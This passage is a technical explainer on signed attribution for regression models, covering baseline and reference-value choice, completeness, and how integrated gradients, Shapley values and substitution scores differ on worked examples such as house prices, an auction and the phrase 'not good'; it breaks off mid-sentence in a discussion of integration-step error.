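# Signed attribution for regression models and the choice of baseline in learned embedding spaces

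## What a signed contribution to a numerical prediction is

A regression model outputs a number on a continuous scale, such as the price of a house, the energy of a molecule or the reward for a chatbot's answer. Signed attribution methods explain one such prediction by splitting it into amounts, one for each part of the input. An amount is positive if that part raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Raising and lowering are relative to a starting point, so every split also involves a second input, the baseline, which represents a neutral or empty case. For a house, the baseline might be a typical house in the same town. Most of the difficulty in this subject arises because a neutral sentence is much harder to define.

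In symbols, the model is a function $f$ that takes $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns one number. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write $x'$ for the baseline and $\phi_i$ for the signed contribution of feature $i$, also known as its attribution score. A large positive score means that the feature strongly increased the output, and a large negative score that it strongly decreased it. Most methods aim for a property with the name completeness:

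$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

The scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction for the input and its prediction for the baseline. The literature also calls this property local accuracy, efficiency or conservation. The scores add up to the prediction itself only if the model's output at the baseline is zero.

### The linear case

The simplest regression model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds a constant: $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Write down the same formula for the baseline, subtract, and the constant cancels:

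$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x'_i).$$

The right side has one term per feature, so the obvious score for feature $i$ is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline value. These scores satisfy completeness because they sum to the difference between the model's prediction and its prediction at the baseline.

A made-up model for pricing houses starts from 60,000 dollars, adds 2,500 for each square metre of floor, and subtracts 1,000 for each year of age and 8,000 for each kilometre to the nearest station. The baseline is a typical house in the town.

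| Feature | This house | Typical house | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 120 m² | 100 m² | +2,500 dollars per m² | +50,000 dollars |
| Age | 35 years | 20 years | −1,000 dollars per year | −15,000 dollars |
| Distance to station | 1 km | 2 km | −8,000 dollars per km | +8,000 dollars |

The model predicts a price of 317,000 dollars for this house and 274,000 for the typical one. The contributions in the last column add up to the difference of 43,000 dollars. Distance has a negative weight but a positive contribution because this house is closer to the station than usual, so the sign of a contribution can't be read from the weight alone.

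The scores come out in dollars, since dollars per kilometre times kilometres is dollars. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, regard this as one of the main attractions of explaining regression. An amount of money or energy that belongs to one part of the input can be used directly, for instance to set a price, in ways that an abstract class score cannot. They consider completeness crucial for reading scores this way, but warn that a simple rescaling can make any set of scores add up to the right total, and that the rescaled scores are unlikely to reflect what each variable contributed. So a correct total is rather weak evidence that the individual scores are right.

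Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, point out that attribution is ill-defined without a baseline, even for a linear model, and that the common answer, that feature $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, is correct only if the baseline is zero for every feature. For the house above, weight times value gives +300,000 dollars for floor area, −35,000 for age and −8,000 for distance. These scores also satisfy completeness, since they sum to 257,000 dollars, the difference between the model's output for the house and its output of 60,000 for an all-zero input. But the score for distance to the station has changed sign, although the house and the model are the same, because the comparison is now with a brand-new building that has no floor area and stands at the station. Every score of the form weight times value uses this all-zero baseline, though nobody would choose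 such a building for comparison on purpose.

A feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, which can be absurd. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. With an all-zero baseline, a blood sugar level of zero would get a score of zero, even though it would be fatal.

In a linear model, each feature's score depends on the baseline only through that feature's own baseline value, but this stops being true once features interact. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, raising either feature alone leaves the output at 0 and raising both lifts it to 1, so the standard methods (integrated gradients and Shapley values) give each feature one half. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, the first feature is already at its input value,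 so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. The second feature's score doubles even though its own baseline value is 0 in both cases.

### Contribution and sensitivity

The weight in the house model is a sensitivity, which is how fast the output would change if the feature moved slightly from its current value. For a nonlinear model, the gradient (the list of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each feature) gives the sensitivities. A contribution is how much the output changed because of the feature's whole distance from the baseline. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) explains that units alone distinguish the two. Sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, and contribution in units of output.

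People still confuse gradients with contributions, perhaps because gradients are so easy to compute. An example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, shows why this is a mistake. A function of one feature rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The output rises by 1 between them, and the one feature accounts for all of that increase, but the gradient at the input is zero. Similarly, if floor area stops adding value above 200 square metres in a house-price model, the gradient would give it no importance for a house of 400 square metres. This is called saturation, and neural networks are prone to it.

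*Investigating the fidelity* gives an example in which gradients and contributions rank two features in opposite orders. Let $f = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$, evaluated at $(0, 0)$, where the output is 1. The gradient is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, but the sine term contributes 0 to the output and the cosine term contributes 1. These contributions depend on an unstated baseline. The second feature gets a contribution of 1 only if the cosine is zero at the baseline, as it is at $X_2 = \pi/2$. If the baseline were $(0, 0)$, it would be the same as the input, and both contributions would be zero.

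The same thing happens with trained networks. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes a regression task in which three features have linear effects and one has a quadratic effect. For the linear features, the gradient method returned a relevance close to one regardless of the feature's effect on the particular prediction. These scores give the slopes correctly but don't measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. SmoothGrad, a variant that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, made the scores less noisy but did not fix this problem.

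*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no score can both depend on the model's local behaviour in the way a gradient does and satisfy completeness. Wherever the model is linear, the gradient is constant, so scores that depend on the model in this way are constant too. The gap between the prediction and the baseline prediction still changes as the input moves, so the scores cannot always add up to it.

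How much this matters in practice depends on the model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a network trained to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos. The correlation between sensitivity scores and scores that multiply the gradient by the input was between −0.08 and 0.02. For magnitudes alone, it rose to as much as 0.35. The two kinds of score therefore agreed a little on which variables mattered, but showed almost no agreement when signs were included. This is a toy system with three inputs, but the network forecast it almost perfectly, so poor fit does not explain the low correlations.

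The literature does not use the terms "local attribution" and "global attribution" consistently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses "local attribution" for gradients and "global attribution" for effects relative to a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) nearly reverses this, calling the coefficients of a linear regression the "global" attribution and the coefficients times the inputs the "local" one.

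### When the input is text

A model can multiply a floor area by a weight, but it has to convert text to numbers first. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each one in an embedding table. The table has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector of $D$ numbers learned during training, called the token's embedding. The rest of the model's computation is arithmetic on these vectors.

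The linear rule carries over with hardly any change. If the model gives token $t$ a weight vector $w_t$, the token's contribution is the dot product

$$\phi_t = w_t \cdot (e_t - e'_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the token's embedding and $e'_t$ is the baseline vector in its place. Suppose a model predicts star ratings from reviews, with two-dimensional embeddings. The word "superb" has the embedding $(0.9, 0.4)$, the baseline vector is $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the weights are $(2, 1)$. The two dimensions contribute 1.4 and 0.3 stars, and the word contributes +1.7. Single dimensions of an embedding rarely mean anything to a reader, so it makes sense to add them up, and completeness survives because the addition only groups terms. In *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023), a study of online advertisements, the researchers also summed over the dimensions but then normalised the result. For a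 classifier that does little harm. For a regression model it would throw away the stars or the dollars.

Sensitivity is harder to interpret for text than for houses. The gradient with respect to an embedding is a list of $D$ slopes, with no single sign. One method averages their absolute values, but *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) notes that the result doesn't show the direction of a word's contribution. Words also don't vary continuously as a house's floor area does, so a tiny step away from the vector for "cheap" doesn't lead to another word.

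Researchers commonly multiply the gradient by the embedding to get a signed effect for a word. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) classifies this product as a measure of contribution and the plain gradient as a measure of sensitivity. *ABLE* (2026) uses the product to score the tokens of a question. The product is the linear rule above with the gradient in place of the weights and a vector of zeros as the baseline. The baseline determines what the attribution measures, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains for token embeddings, but a baseline of zeros is easy to overlook because it drops out of the formula.

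### Why the sign matters more for a number than for a class

A classifier's output determines what the sign of a contribution means. If the classifier outputs a score for "cat", with a threshold between "cat" and "not a cat", then a positive contribution is evidence for a cat and a negative one is evidence against. Often the user doesn't even need the sign. Letzgus and colleagues observe that explanations of classifiers are mostly presented as heatmaps or lists of top features, and that benchmarks tend to check only which features matter most. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots absolute attribution values for its image classifier.

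Without their signs, the contributions for the house become 50,000, 15,000 and 8,000 dollars. They sum to 73,000 dollars, which is not the difference between any two prices in the example, and the buyer can no longer tell that the building's age lowered the price.

Keeping the signs is not enough, because a regression model has no threshold to give them meaning. A prediction of 317,000 dollars is high for this town and might be low for the next one. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the user has to supply the comparison as part of the question, for example by asking why an item costs 1,200 dollars when it usually costs 1,000. The number the prediction is compared with is the reference value. Mamalakis and colleagues make much the same point about inputs. Classification already has decision boundaries, but in regression the choice of baseline has to create them.

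In their own experiment, they trained a neural network to take a map of one year's surface temperatures from a climate simulation and predict the global mean temperature, averaged over many simulations. For the 2022 map it predicted 15.4°C. When the baseline was the average map of 1850–1880, for which the network's output was 14.1°C, the scores had to sum to +1.3°C. When it was the average map of 2070–2100, for which the output was 18°C, they had to sum to −2.6°C. The Himalayas and eastern Asia stood out in both cases, with positive contributions against the first baseline and negative ones against the second. Both maps of scores are correct, but a reader who saw only one of them, without being told its baseline, could not tell whether the Himalayas had pushed the prediction up or down.

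### What the analyst has to decide

To get signed scores from a regression model, an analyst has to make several choices that the model does not determine. The analyst needs an output value to compare the prediction with and a baseline, which can be a single input or a collection of inputs with the scores averaged. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) provides for both kinds of baseline. Few models of interest are linear, so the analyst also needs a method that extends the weight-times-difference rule to curves and interactions. The analyst must then decide whether to report every score or total the positive and negative ones separately, and how to check that the signs are right. Sarpong and Commey want published studies to state the assumptions behind their attributions, including what it means for a feature to be absent. Stating them takes one sentence for a house with three features but can take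 much more work for a model whose inputs are learned vectors.

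## Choosing the value the prediction is compared with

The scores add up to the prediction minus the reference value. In the house example the reference value was 274,000 dollars, so a prediction below that would have made the total negative. A baseline whose output is close to zero is commonly recommended and suits many classifiers, but it often makes little sense for regression.

### Where the zero comes from

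*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is near zero, so that a reader can treat the attributions as shares of the output and ignore the baseline. For one molecule in the paper's chemistry example, pairs of bonded atoms account for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. Percentages like these only make sense if the baseline's own score is negligible.

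The paper defines its method for models with outputs between 0 and 1. For a classifier, an output of zero means no support for the class. Other methods explain the logit, the raw score before the classifier turns it into a probability. With two classes, a logit of zero is the decision threshold. Zero has a definite meaning in both cases, but the paper does not consider a zero score sufficient for a baseline. The baseline should also contain no signal, as a black image does, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can produce a score of zero for "elephant".

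For classifiers, one can define "no evidence" without first choosing an input. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses as its reference the output that gives every class the same probability. An open-ended regression scale has no equivalent value.

The zero of a regression scale may be only a convention. For a model that predicts global temperature, a baseline with an output near zero would be a planet at the freezing point of water if the output is in Celsius, but at about −18°C if it is in Fahrenheit. Analysts also often standardise targets before training by subtracting the average outcome and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes zero the average outcome. For a house-price model trained this way, a baseline with an output near zero would be a house of average price before the conversion back to dollars and a worthless one afterwards. With a fixed baseline, the conversion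 itself does no harm because it multiplies every attribution score by the same positive number. Letzgus and colleagues recommend converting before explaining the predictions, so that the scores are in the original units.

Inputs have the same problem. Higgs and colleagues point out that in the Lorenz-63 system, an all-zero input in raw coordinates is a state the system never visits. With standardised inputs, it is the average state. A method with a built-in zero baseline can therefore make a reasonable or an absurd comparison, depending on how the data were prepared.

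### The auction example

Because the reference value is part of the user's question, Letzgus and colleagues consider it impossible to recommend one value for every purpose.

Their example is an auction in which the price is the highest bid. Bidder A offers 1,100 and bidder B offers 900, so the price is 1,100. Each bidder's Shapley value is the part of the price attributed to that bidder. It is the average change in price when that bidder is added, taken over every possible order of adding the bidders one at a time. Suppose both bids start at zero. If A comes first, the price rises by 1,100 and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, the price rises by 900 and A then adds 200. A's average is 650 and B's is 450.

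Now suppose the seller values the item at 1,000, will not sell for less, and wants to know who produced the gain of 100. B can't have produced it, because B would not have paid even 1,000. For the calculation to show this, its output has to be the seller's gain, which is the price minus 1,000, or zero if the price is below 1,000. Replacing negative values with zero is called clipping. A alone then produces a gain of 100, B alone produces none, and the two together produce 100.

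| Comparison | Bidder A (1,100) | Bidder B (900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price against 0 | +650 | +450 | +1,100 |
| Price against 1,000, clipped | +100 | 0 | +100 |

The clipping is essential because scores depend on differences in output, and subtracting 1,000 from every output doesn't change those differences. Without clipping, A and B would still get 650 and 450 when starting from bids of zero, although the gap to explain is only 100.

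Letzgus and colleagues object to avoiding the choice of a reference value by explaining a classifier that only decides whether the price is above 1,000, because many functions share that threshold. The price is one of them, and the square of the price divided by 1,000 is another. At a price of 1,100, the second function gives 1,210, so the explanation would divide a gain of 210 among the bidders, although the actual gain was 100.

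### One reference value, many baselines

To explain a price against 1,000 without clipping, the analyst needs a baseline input for which the model outputs 1,000. Letzgus and colleagues call such an input a root point, because the output minus the reference value is zero there. A model usually has many root points. In the auction, the price is 1,000 when A bids 1,000 and B bids 0, and also when A bids 0 and B bids 1,000.

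Starting from the first pair of bids, A scores +100 and B scores 0. Starting from the second pair, A scores +150 and B scores −50. B's score is negative because in one of the two orders B's bid drops from 1,000 to 900 while A's is still zero, which lowers the price by 100. The actual bids, the auction rule and the reference value are the same in both calculations. Stating a reference value therefore determines the sum of the scores, but not the individual scores or even their signs.

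Letzgus and colleagues warn that choosing a single root point can bias the explanation. They describe four ways of dealing with this.

One option is to average the scores over several root points. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and it takes more computation. Equal weights on the two pairs of bids would give A +125 and B −25, and other weights would give different scores.

Clipping lets the analyst keep the original baseline, as in the auction. It works if the output at that baseline is zero and the reference value lies between zero and the prediction. But if a positive prediction is below the reference value, the clipped output is zero at both the input and the baseline, so there is no difference to attribute. For example, an analyst could not use clipping to find out why a house is worth 250,000 dollars rather than 274,000. This is a serious gap for signed attribution, because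 in these cases the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones.

Retraining and restructuring are meant for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the output back through the network, layer by layer, to the inputs. It needs no baseline input, but subtracting the reference value from the output only changes a constant in the last layer. The method typically leaves that constant unexplained, so the scores stay much the same.

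With retraining, a second network learns to predict the difference from the reference value, using examples whose outputs fall within a chosen range. The analyst has to freeze the constant in the last layer, or the network may account for the shift just by changing that constant. The second network can also compute the same predictions in a different way, and its scores would then misrepresent the original model.

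Restructuring keeps the original network but rewrites its last layers. The output is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. The method caps these activations at a shared ceiling and lowers it until the weighted sum equals the difference between the prediction and the reference value. In the auction, a small network can compute the price as 1,000 (half the sum of the bids) plus 100 (half the gap between them). With a reference value of 1,000, the difference is 100, so the ceiling reduces both parts to 50. The gap between the bids supplies half of this difference, compared with one eleventh of the original output, so the scores depend much more on who bid higher. The predictions don't change, but the method only works for networks that end in a suitable pair of layers.

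### How well the remedies work

Letzgus and colleagues tested retraining and restructuring on five small datasets with between 4 and 13 features. Three were synthetic, including an eight-bidder version of the auction, and the other two concerned diabetes and Boston house prices. They trained a network with 256 hidden neurons on each dataset and took clipped Shapley values as the correct scores. They measured squared error, scaled so that random scores with the right total have an error of 1.

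They compared the two methods with two corrections that take little computation. One subtracts an equal share of the reference value from every score, and the other multiplies all scores by the same factor so that they add up to the new total. In the auction, where the clipped Shapley values are 100 and 0, the first correction would turn scores of 650 and 450 into 150 and −50, and the second would turn them into about 59 and 41.

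Across the datasets, restructuring produced errors more than 22% lower than rescaling did, ranging from about 15% lower on the auction data to 34% lower on one of the other synthetic sets. Retraining reduced the error by 17% overall, but by only 3% on the Boston data. Subtracting equal shares did very badly, with errors of up to 47. Restructuring's errors were still not small, ranging from 0.12 to 0.61, with the largest on the Boston data at the highest of the three reference values.

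The test measures agreement with clipped Shapley values, another attribution method, so its results are only as reliable as that method. Clipping requires a reference value below the prediction, so the researchers left out every case in which the scores should have had a negative total. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about predictions that are lower than expected.

Letzgus and colleagues compared reference values for a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, but only by inspecting heatmaps. With a reference value of 10 years, almost the whole face of a 96-year-old contributed positively. With a reference value of 80, the positive contributions came mainly from the area around the eyes. For a baby, the scores were mostly negative, and a reference value of 10 again highlighted the eyes. A distant reference value tends to give most of the input the same sign, which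 tells the reader little. They conclude that a nearby value is often more interesting.

Their second application shows that zero can be a poor reference value even when it has a physical meaning. The network they explained predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms, so zero means the atoms are already apart. With zero as the reference value, most of the scores went to the atoms, and the differences between bonds were hard to see. The researchers then retrained the network with a reference value based on the average energy per atom in molecules that have only single bonds, and double bonds and an aromatic ring stood out. When they stretched one carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångström, the scores around it fell sharply and some turned negative, while the zero-reference heatmap hardly changed.

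Part of that contrast may come from the retraining. The two networks were about equally accurate, but they predicted energy drops of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts for the stretched molecule, so the heatmaps show attributions for different predictions.

### Four baselines for one temperature map

Mamalakis and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed only the baseline. They used the historical and future averages, a map of zeros, and the map for 2025. The network predicted a global temperature of 15.4°C from the 2022 map and was accurate to about 0.07°C on simulations not used in training.

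| Baseline map | Output at baseline | Scores add up to | Where the main contributions were |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

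Using the map of zeros as the baseline amounts to asking why the Earth is not at freezing point. The answer is roughly that the tropics and subtropics hold a lot of heat, which is correct but of little use to someone studying climate change. The Himalayas contributed little in this comparison, although they were among the strongest contributors against the 1850–1880 baseline. Many parts of the deep tropics had large scores against zero but no notable ones against the other three baselines.

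In the comparison with 2025, the two maps differed a lot in the eastern Pacific because the 2025 map contained a strong El Niño pattern there, yet the region received little attribution. The researchers infer that the network had learned to ignore El Niño, as it should, because its task was to predict an average over many simulations, in which such fluctuations cancel out. A baseline of zeros would not have isolated how the network treats El Niño.

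They ran all four comparisons with both integrated gradients and Deep SHAP, an approximation to Shapley values for neural networks. For the same baseline, the two methods gave almost identical maps, so the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method, at least for this small and nearly linear network. Two methods may therefore disagree only because they use different baselines, and Mamalakis and colleagues note that geoscientists rarely report which baseline they used.

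The experiment changed both the reference value and the baseline map each time, so it does not separate their effects. Other maps would also have produced an output of 14.1°C, and the auction shows that they could have given different scores.

### Is there a good default?

Mamalakis and colleagues see the freedom to choose this value as an advantage, because a scientist can use different values to answer different questions about the same model. But people often want an explanation without having a particular comparison in mind, and the software still has to use some value.

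Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, argues that the default reference value for regression should be the mean outcome. On this view, a neutral prediction is the one you would make knowing nothing about the case, and any other reference value brings in extra information. The mean is the best such guess under squared error. Under absolute error, the best constant guess is the median, so the same argument would lead to a different default.

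The mean outcome can differ from the model's output for the average input. Suppose two bidders each bid either 0 or 1,000, independently and with equal probability, and the price is the higher bid. The price is 1,000 in three cases out of four, so the mean price is 750. But the average bid is 500, and two bids of 500 give a price of 500. An analyst who uses the average input as the baseline would explain the distance from 500 rather than from the mean price. For a linear model whose predictions are right on average, the output for the average input equals the mean outcome.

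When outcomes fall into separate groups, the mean can be a value that no real case has. This auction, for example, never ends at 750, so "why 1,000 rather than 750?" is an odd question. The mean also depends on the population, and the model's training data may not match the population the user has in mind. For an unusual case, the mean is a distant reference value and has the drawback illustrated by the photographs of faces. If a mansion's price were compared with the average in town, nearly every feature would push the price up.

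Hentschel accepts that some questions call for a reference value other than the mean. A rejected loan application is naturally compared with accepted ones to explain the rejection, and a newborn girl's predicted adult height might be compared with the average for girls. The disagreement with Letzgus and colleagues is narrower than it first appears, because they also accept that a specific question determines the reference value. The two sides differ on whether there is a neutral value when there is no specific question. The mean seems a better default than zero because it does not depend on where the scale starts, but if the user can name a comparison, there is little reason to use either.

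Many baselines can have the same prediction, so even a well-chosen mean does not determine which baseline to use. Hentschel addresses this by averaging over real examples whose predictions are close to the mean. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) applies the same idea to Shapley values. In that paper's toy regression, two sets of baselines with the same reference value of 2 gave the second feature average scores of −1.62 and −0.56. A random sample of 100 examples, with a reference value of 2.17, gave it +0.04.

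## Computing signed scores

In a linear model, each feature's score is its weight times its difference from the baseline. When features interact, different methods can give the same word different scores, and even different signs. Four methods that can disagree in this way are integrated gradients, Shapley values, the substitution score, and a first-order estimate of the substitution score.

The phrase "not good" makes a convenient test case. Let $g$ be 1 if "good" is present and 0 if it is absent, let $n$ do the same for "not", and let the model be

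$$f(g, n) = g\,(1 - 2n).$$

| Text | $g$ | $n$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| not | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | −1 |

"Good" raises the output by 1, "not" reverses the effect of "good", and "not" alone does nothing. The baseline is the empty text, so under completeness the scores for the two words in "not good" must sum to −1. In a real text model, 0 would correspond to the baseline vector, 1 to the word's embedding, and 0.5 to the vector halfway between them.

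### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the input can be zero even for a feature that accounts for the whole prediction. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplying by the feature's distance from its baseline value:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

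Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A token's distance from its baseline is a vector, so its score is the dot product of the averaged gradient with $e_t - e'_t$. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) uses this form for text classifiers.

In the example, $g$ and $n$ both equal $\alpha$ along the line. The slope for "good" is $1 - 2\alpha$, which falls from +1 to −1 and averages 0, so "good" scores 0. The model still uses the word, which raises the output in the first half of the line and lowers it by the same amount in the second. The slope for "not" is $-2\alpha$, which falls from 0 to −2 and averages −1, so "not" scores −1.

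Completeness follows from the chain rule. At each point on the line, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of slope times distance. Integrating this rate from baseline to input gives the total change in output, and integrating each feature's term gives that feature's score, so the scores sum to the total change.

A real regression model behaves much like the toy one. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, applied the method to BERTAgent, a language model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. In a sentence saying that people "are not lazy", most of the score went to "not". To score "not lazy" as a unit, the researchers parsed each sentence and added up the scores within grammatical groups. Completeness still holds after this step,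 as it does after adding up the dimensions of an embedding. In the toy example, the group "not good" scores −1.

### Shapley values

As in the auction example, Shapley values average each feature's effect over all orders of adding the features one at a time. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in a set $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. Then

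$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If "good" comes first, it raises the output from 0 to +1, and "not" then lowers it to −1, a change of −2. If "not" comes first, the output stays at 0, and "good" then lowers it to −1. The average change for "good" is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$, and the average for "not" is $(-2 + 0)/2 = -1$. The changes within each order sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, so the averages do too.

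Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley, to distinguish it from versions that define $v(S)$ differently. One popular alternative averages the model's output over the training examples that share the input's values for the features in $S$. With continuous features, often no other example shares any of the input's values. The first feature added then narrows the average to the input itself, so it gets the entire difference between the model's average output and its output for the input. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same signed score, regardless of how the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on a linear regression of diabetes progression in which seven of the ten features had a weight of zero. The alternative gave those seven features non-zero scores, while Baseline Shapley gave them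 zero.

The main drawback is that an exact calculation runs the model on all $2^d$ combinations of present and absent features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. A sentence of 30 tokens has more than a billion combinations. Analysts therefore sample random orders. The scores still satisfy completeness, which holds within every order, but individual scores become noisy, and a score near zero can have the wrong sign.

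Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the model is linear in each feature when the other is held constant. They agree on every function of that kind, but not in general. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so integrated gradients gives it the whole increase of 1. The Shapley calculation gives each feature one half, because the output rises only when the second feature changes from its baseline value to its input value, and each feature is second in one of the two possible orders. The paper calls a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

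### The substitution score and its first-order estimate

Often an analyst only wants to know what would happen to this prediction if one word were missing. The substitution score, also known as occlusion, measures that directly:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i).$$

Removing "good" from "not good" leaves "not", and the output rises from −1 to 0, so "good" scores $-1 - 0 = -1$. Removing "not" leaves "good", and the output rises from −1 to +1, so "not" scores $-1 - 1 = -2$. These scores equal the changes in the Shapley calculation when the word is added last, which is the only case the substitution score uses.

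It takes one run of the model for the full input and one for each token. For long texts, or when every token has many possible replacements, a cheaper estimate uses the gradient at the input:

$$\phi_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} f(x) \cdot (e_i - e'_i).$$

This is the first-order score. One gradient calculation covers all tokens, and with a baseline of zeros the formula becomes gradient times input. At "not good", the slope for "good" is $1 - 2 = -1$ and the slope for "not" is −2. Both distances are 1, so the scores are −1 and −2. They match the substitution scores exactly because the output is linear in each word when the other stays fixed. In a deep network, the slope at the input can differ greatly from the average slope between the word and its replacement, which can make the estimate badly wrong.

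| Method | "good" | "not" | Sum | Cost for $d$ tokens | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | −1 | −1 | One gradient per integration step | Yes, apart from integration error |
| Shapley values | 0 | −1 | −1 | $2^d$ model runs if exact | Yes |
| Substitution score | −1 | −2 | −3 | $d + 1$ model runs | Only without interactions |
| First-order score | −1 | −2 | −3 | One gradient | In general only for linear models |

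Expanding the model as $f = g - 2gn$ shows where the −3 comes from. The first term depends only on "good" and contributes +1. The second requires both words and contributes −2. Removing either word removes the second term, so the substitution method assigns the full −2 to each word, giving scores of $1 - 2 = -1$ for "good" and −2 for "not". Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the −2 equally between the words, giving 0 for "good" and −1 for "not".

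All of these scores are valid, but they serve different purposes. An editor deciding which word to delete needs the substitution scores, which correctly predict that deleting "not" would raise the output by 2. Someone who has to account for the whole prediction, with nothing counted twice, needs integrated gradients or Shapley values. Adding up substitution scores is unreliable, even for small groups of words. The two words' scores sum to −3, but replacing both at once changes the output by only 1. To get a substitution score for a phrase, the analyst has to replace the whole phrase and run the model again.

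"Good" scores −1 by substitution and 0 by the two complete methods, and would score +1 if it were added to an empty text. Anyone who claims that a word "pushed the prediction down" therefore needs to specify both the method and the baseline.

### Approximating the integral

Software can't evaluate the integral exactly for an ordinary network, so it adds up the gradient at $N$ points along the line:

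$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{N}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With $N = 1$, the only point is the input itself and the result is the first-order score. More steps bring the result closer to the integral:

| Steps | "good" | "not" | Sum | Distance from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 2 |
| 10 | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
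| 100 | −0.01 | −1.01 | −1.02 | 0.02 |
| Exact | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The exact score of "good" is zero, but the computed score is negative for every finite number of steps. When a score is smaller in magnitude than the integration error, its sign is uninformative.

The placement of the points matters too. A single point in the middle of the line gives exactly 0 and −1 here, because the slopes change at a constant rate. The midpoint is the simplest case of Gauss–Legendre integration, which chooses positions and weights so that $m$ points are exact for any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, use this by building a network entirely from polynomial operations. With three of their nonlinear blocks, the gradient along the line has degree at most 7, so four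 points integrate it exactly, apart from rounding error. But the network can't use standard components such as ReLU activations and ordinary normalisation layers, so the method doesn't help with a model that is already trained.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total for ordinary networks, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. The usage example in Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, which documents software that also handles regression models, sets 50 Gauss–Legendre steps. Some networks need very few steps. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which splits the output among routes through the network, reports that errors in the total for 1,012 images of the digit 3 start below 1% of the output difference and fall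 quickly as steps increase.

Language models can be much harder. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, on text classification. They measured the relative approximation error,

$$\text{AE} = \left|\frac{\sum_i \tilde\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)}{f(x) - f(x')}\right|,$$

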